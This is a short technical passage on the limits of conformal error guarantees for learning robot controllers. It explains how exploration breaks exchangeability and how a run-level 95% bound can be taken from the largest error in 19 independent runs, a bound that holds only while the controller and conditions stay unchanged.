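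A learning controller easily violates exchangeability because it moves into regions it has not visited before, where its errors are likely to be larger than in the past. The basic guarantee also covers only one new prediction, so over many steps it has the same weakness as a pointwise chance constraint.

To get an error limit that holds for a whole run, the designer can record the largest error in each of several independent runs. Nineteen runs are enough for a 95% limit, which is the largest of the 19 recorded errors. But the next run must use the same controller under the same conditions. If the designer uses the limit to plan more boldly, the robot visits different states, and the 19 runs no longer support the guarantee.
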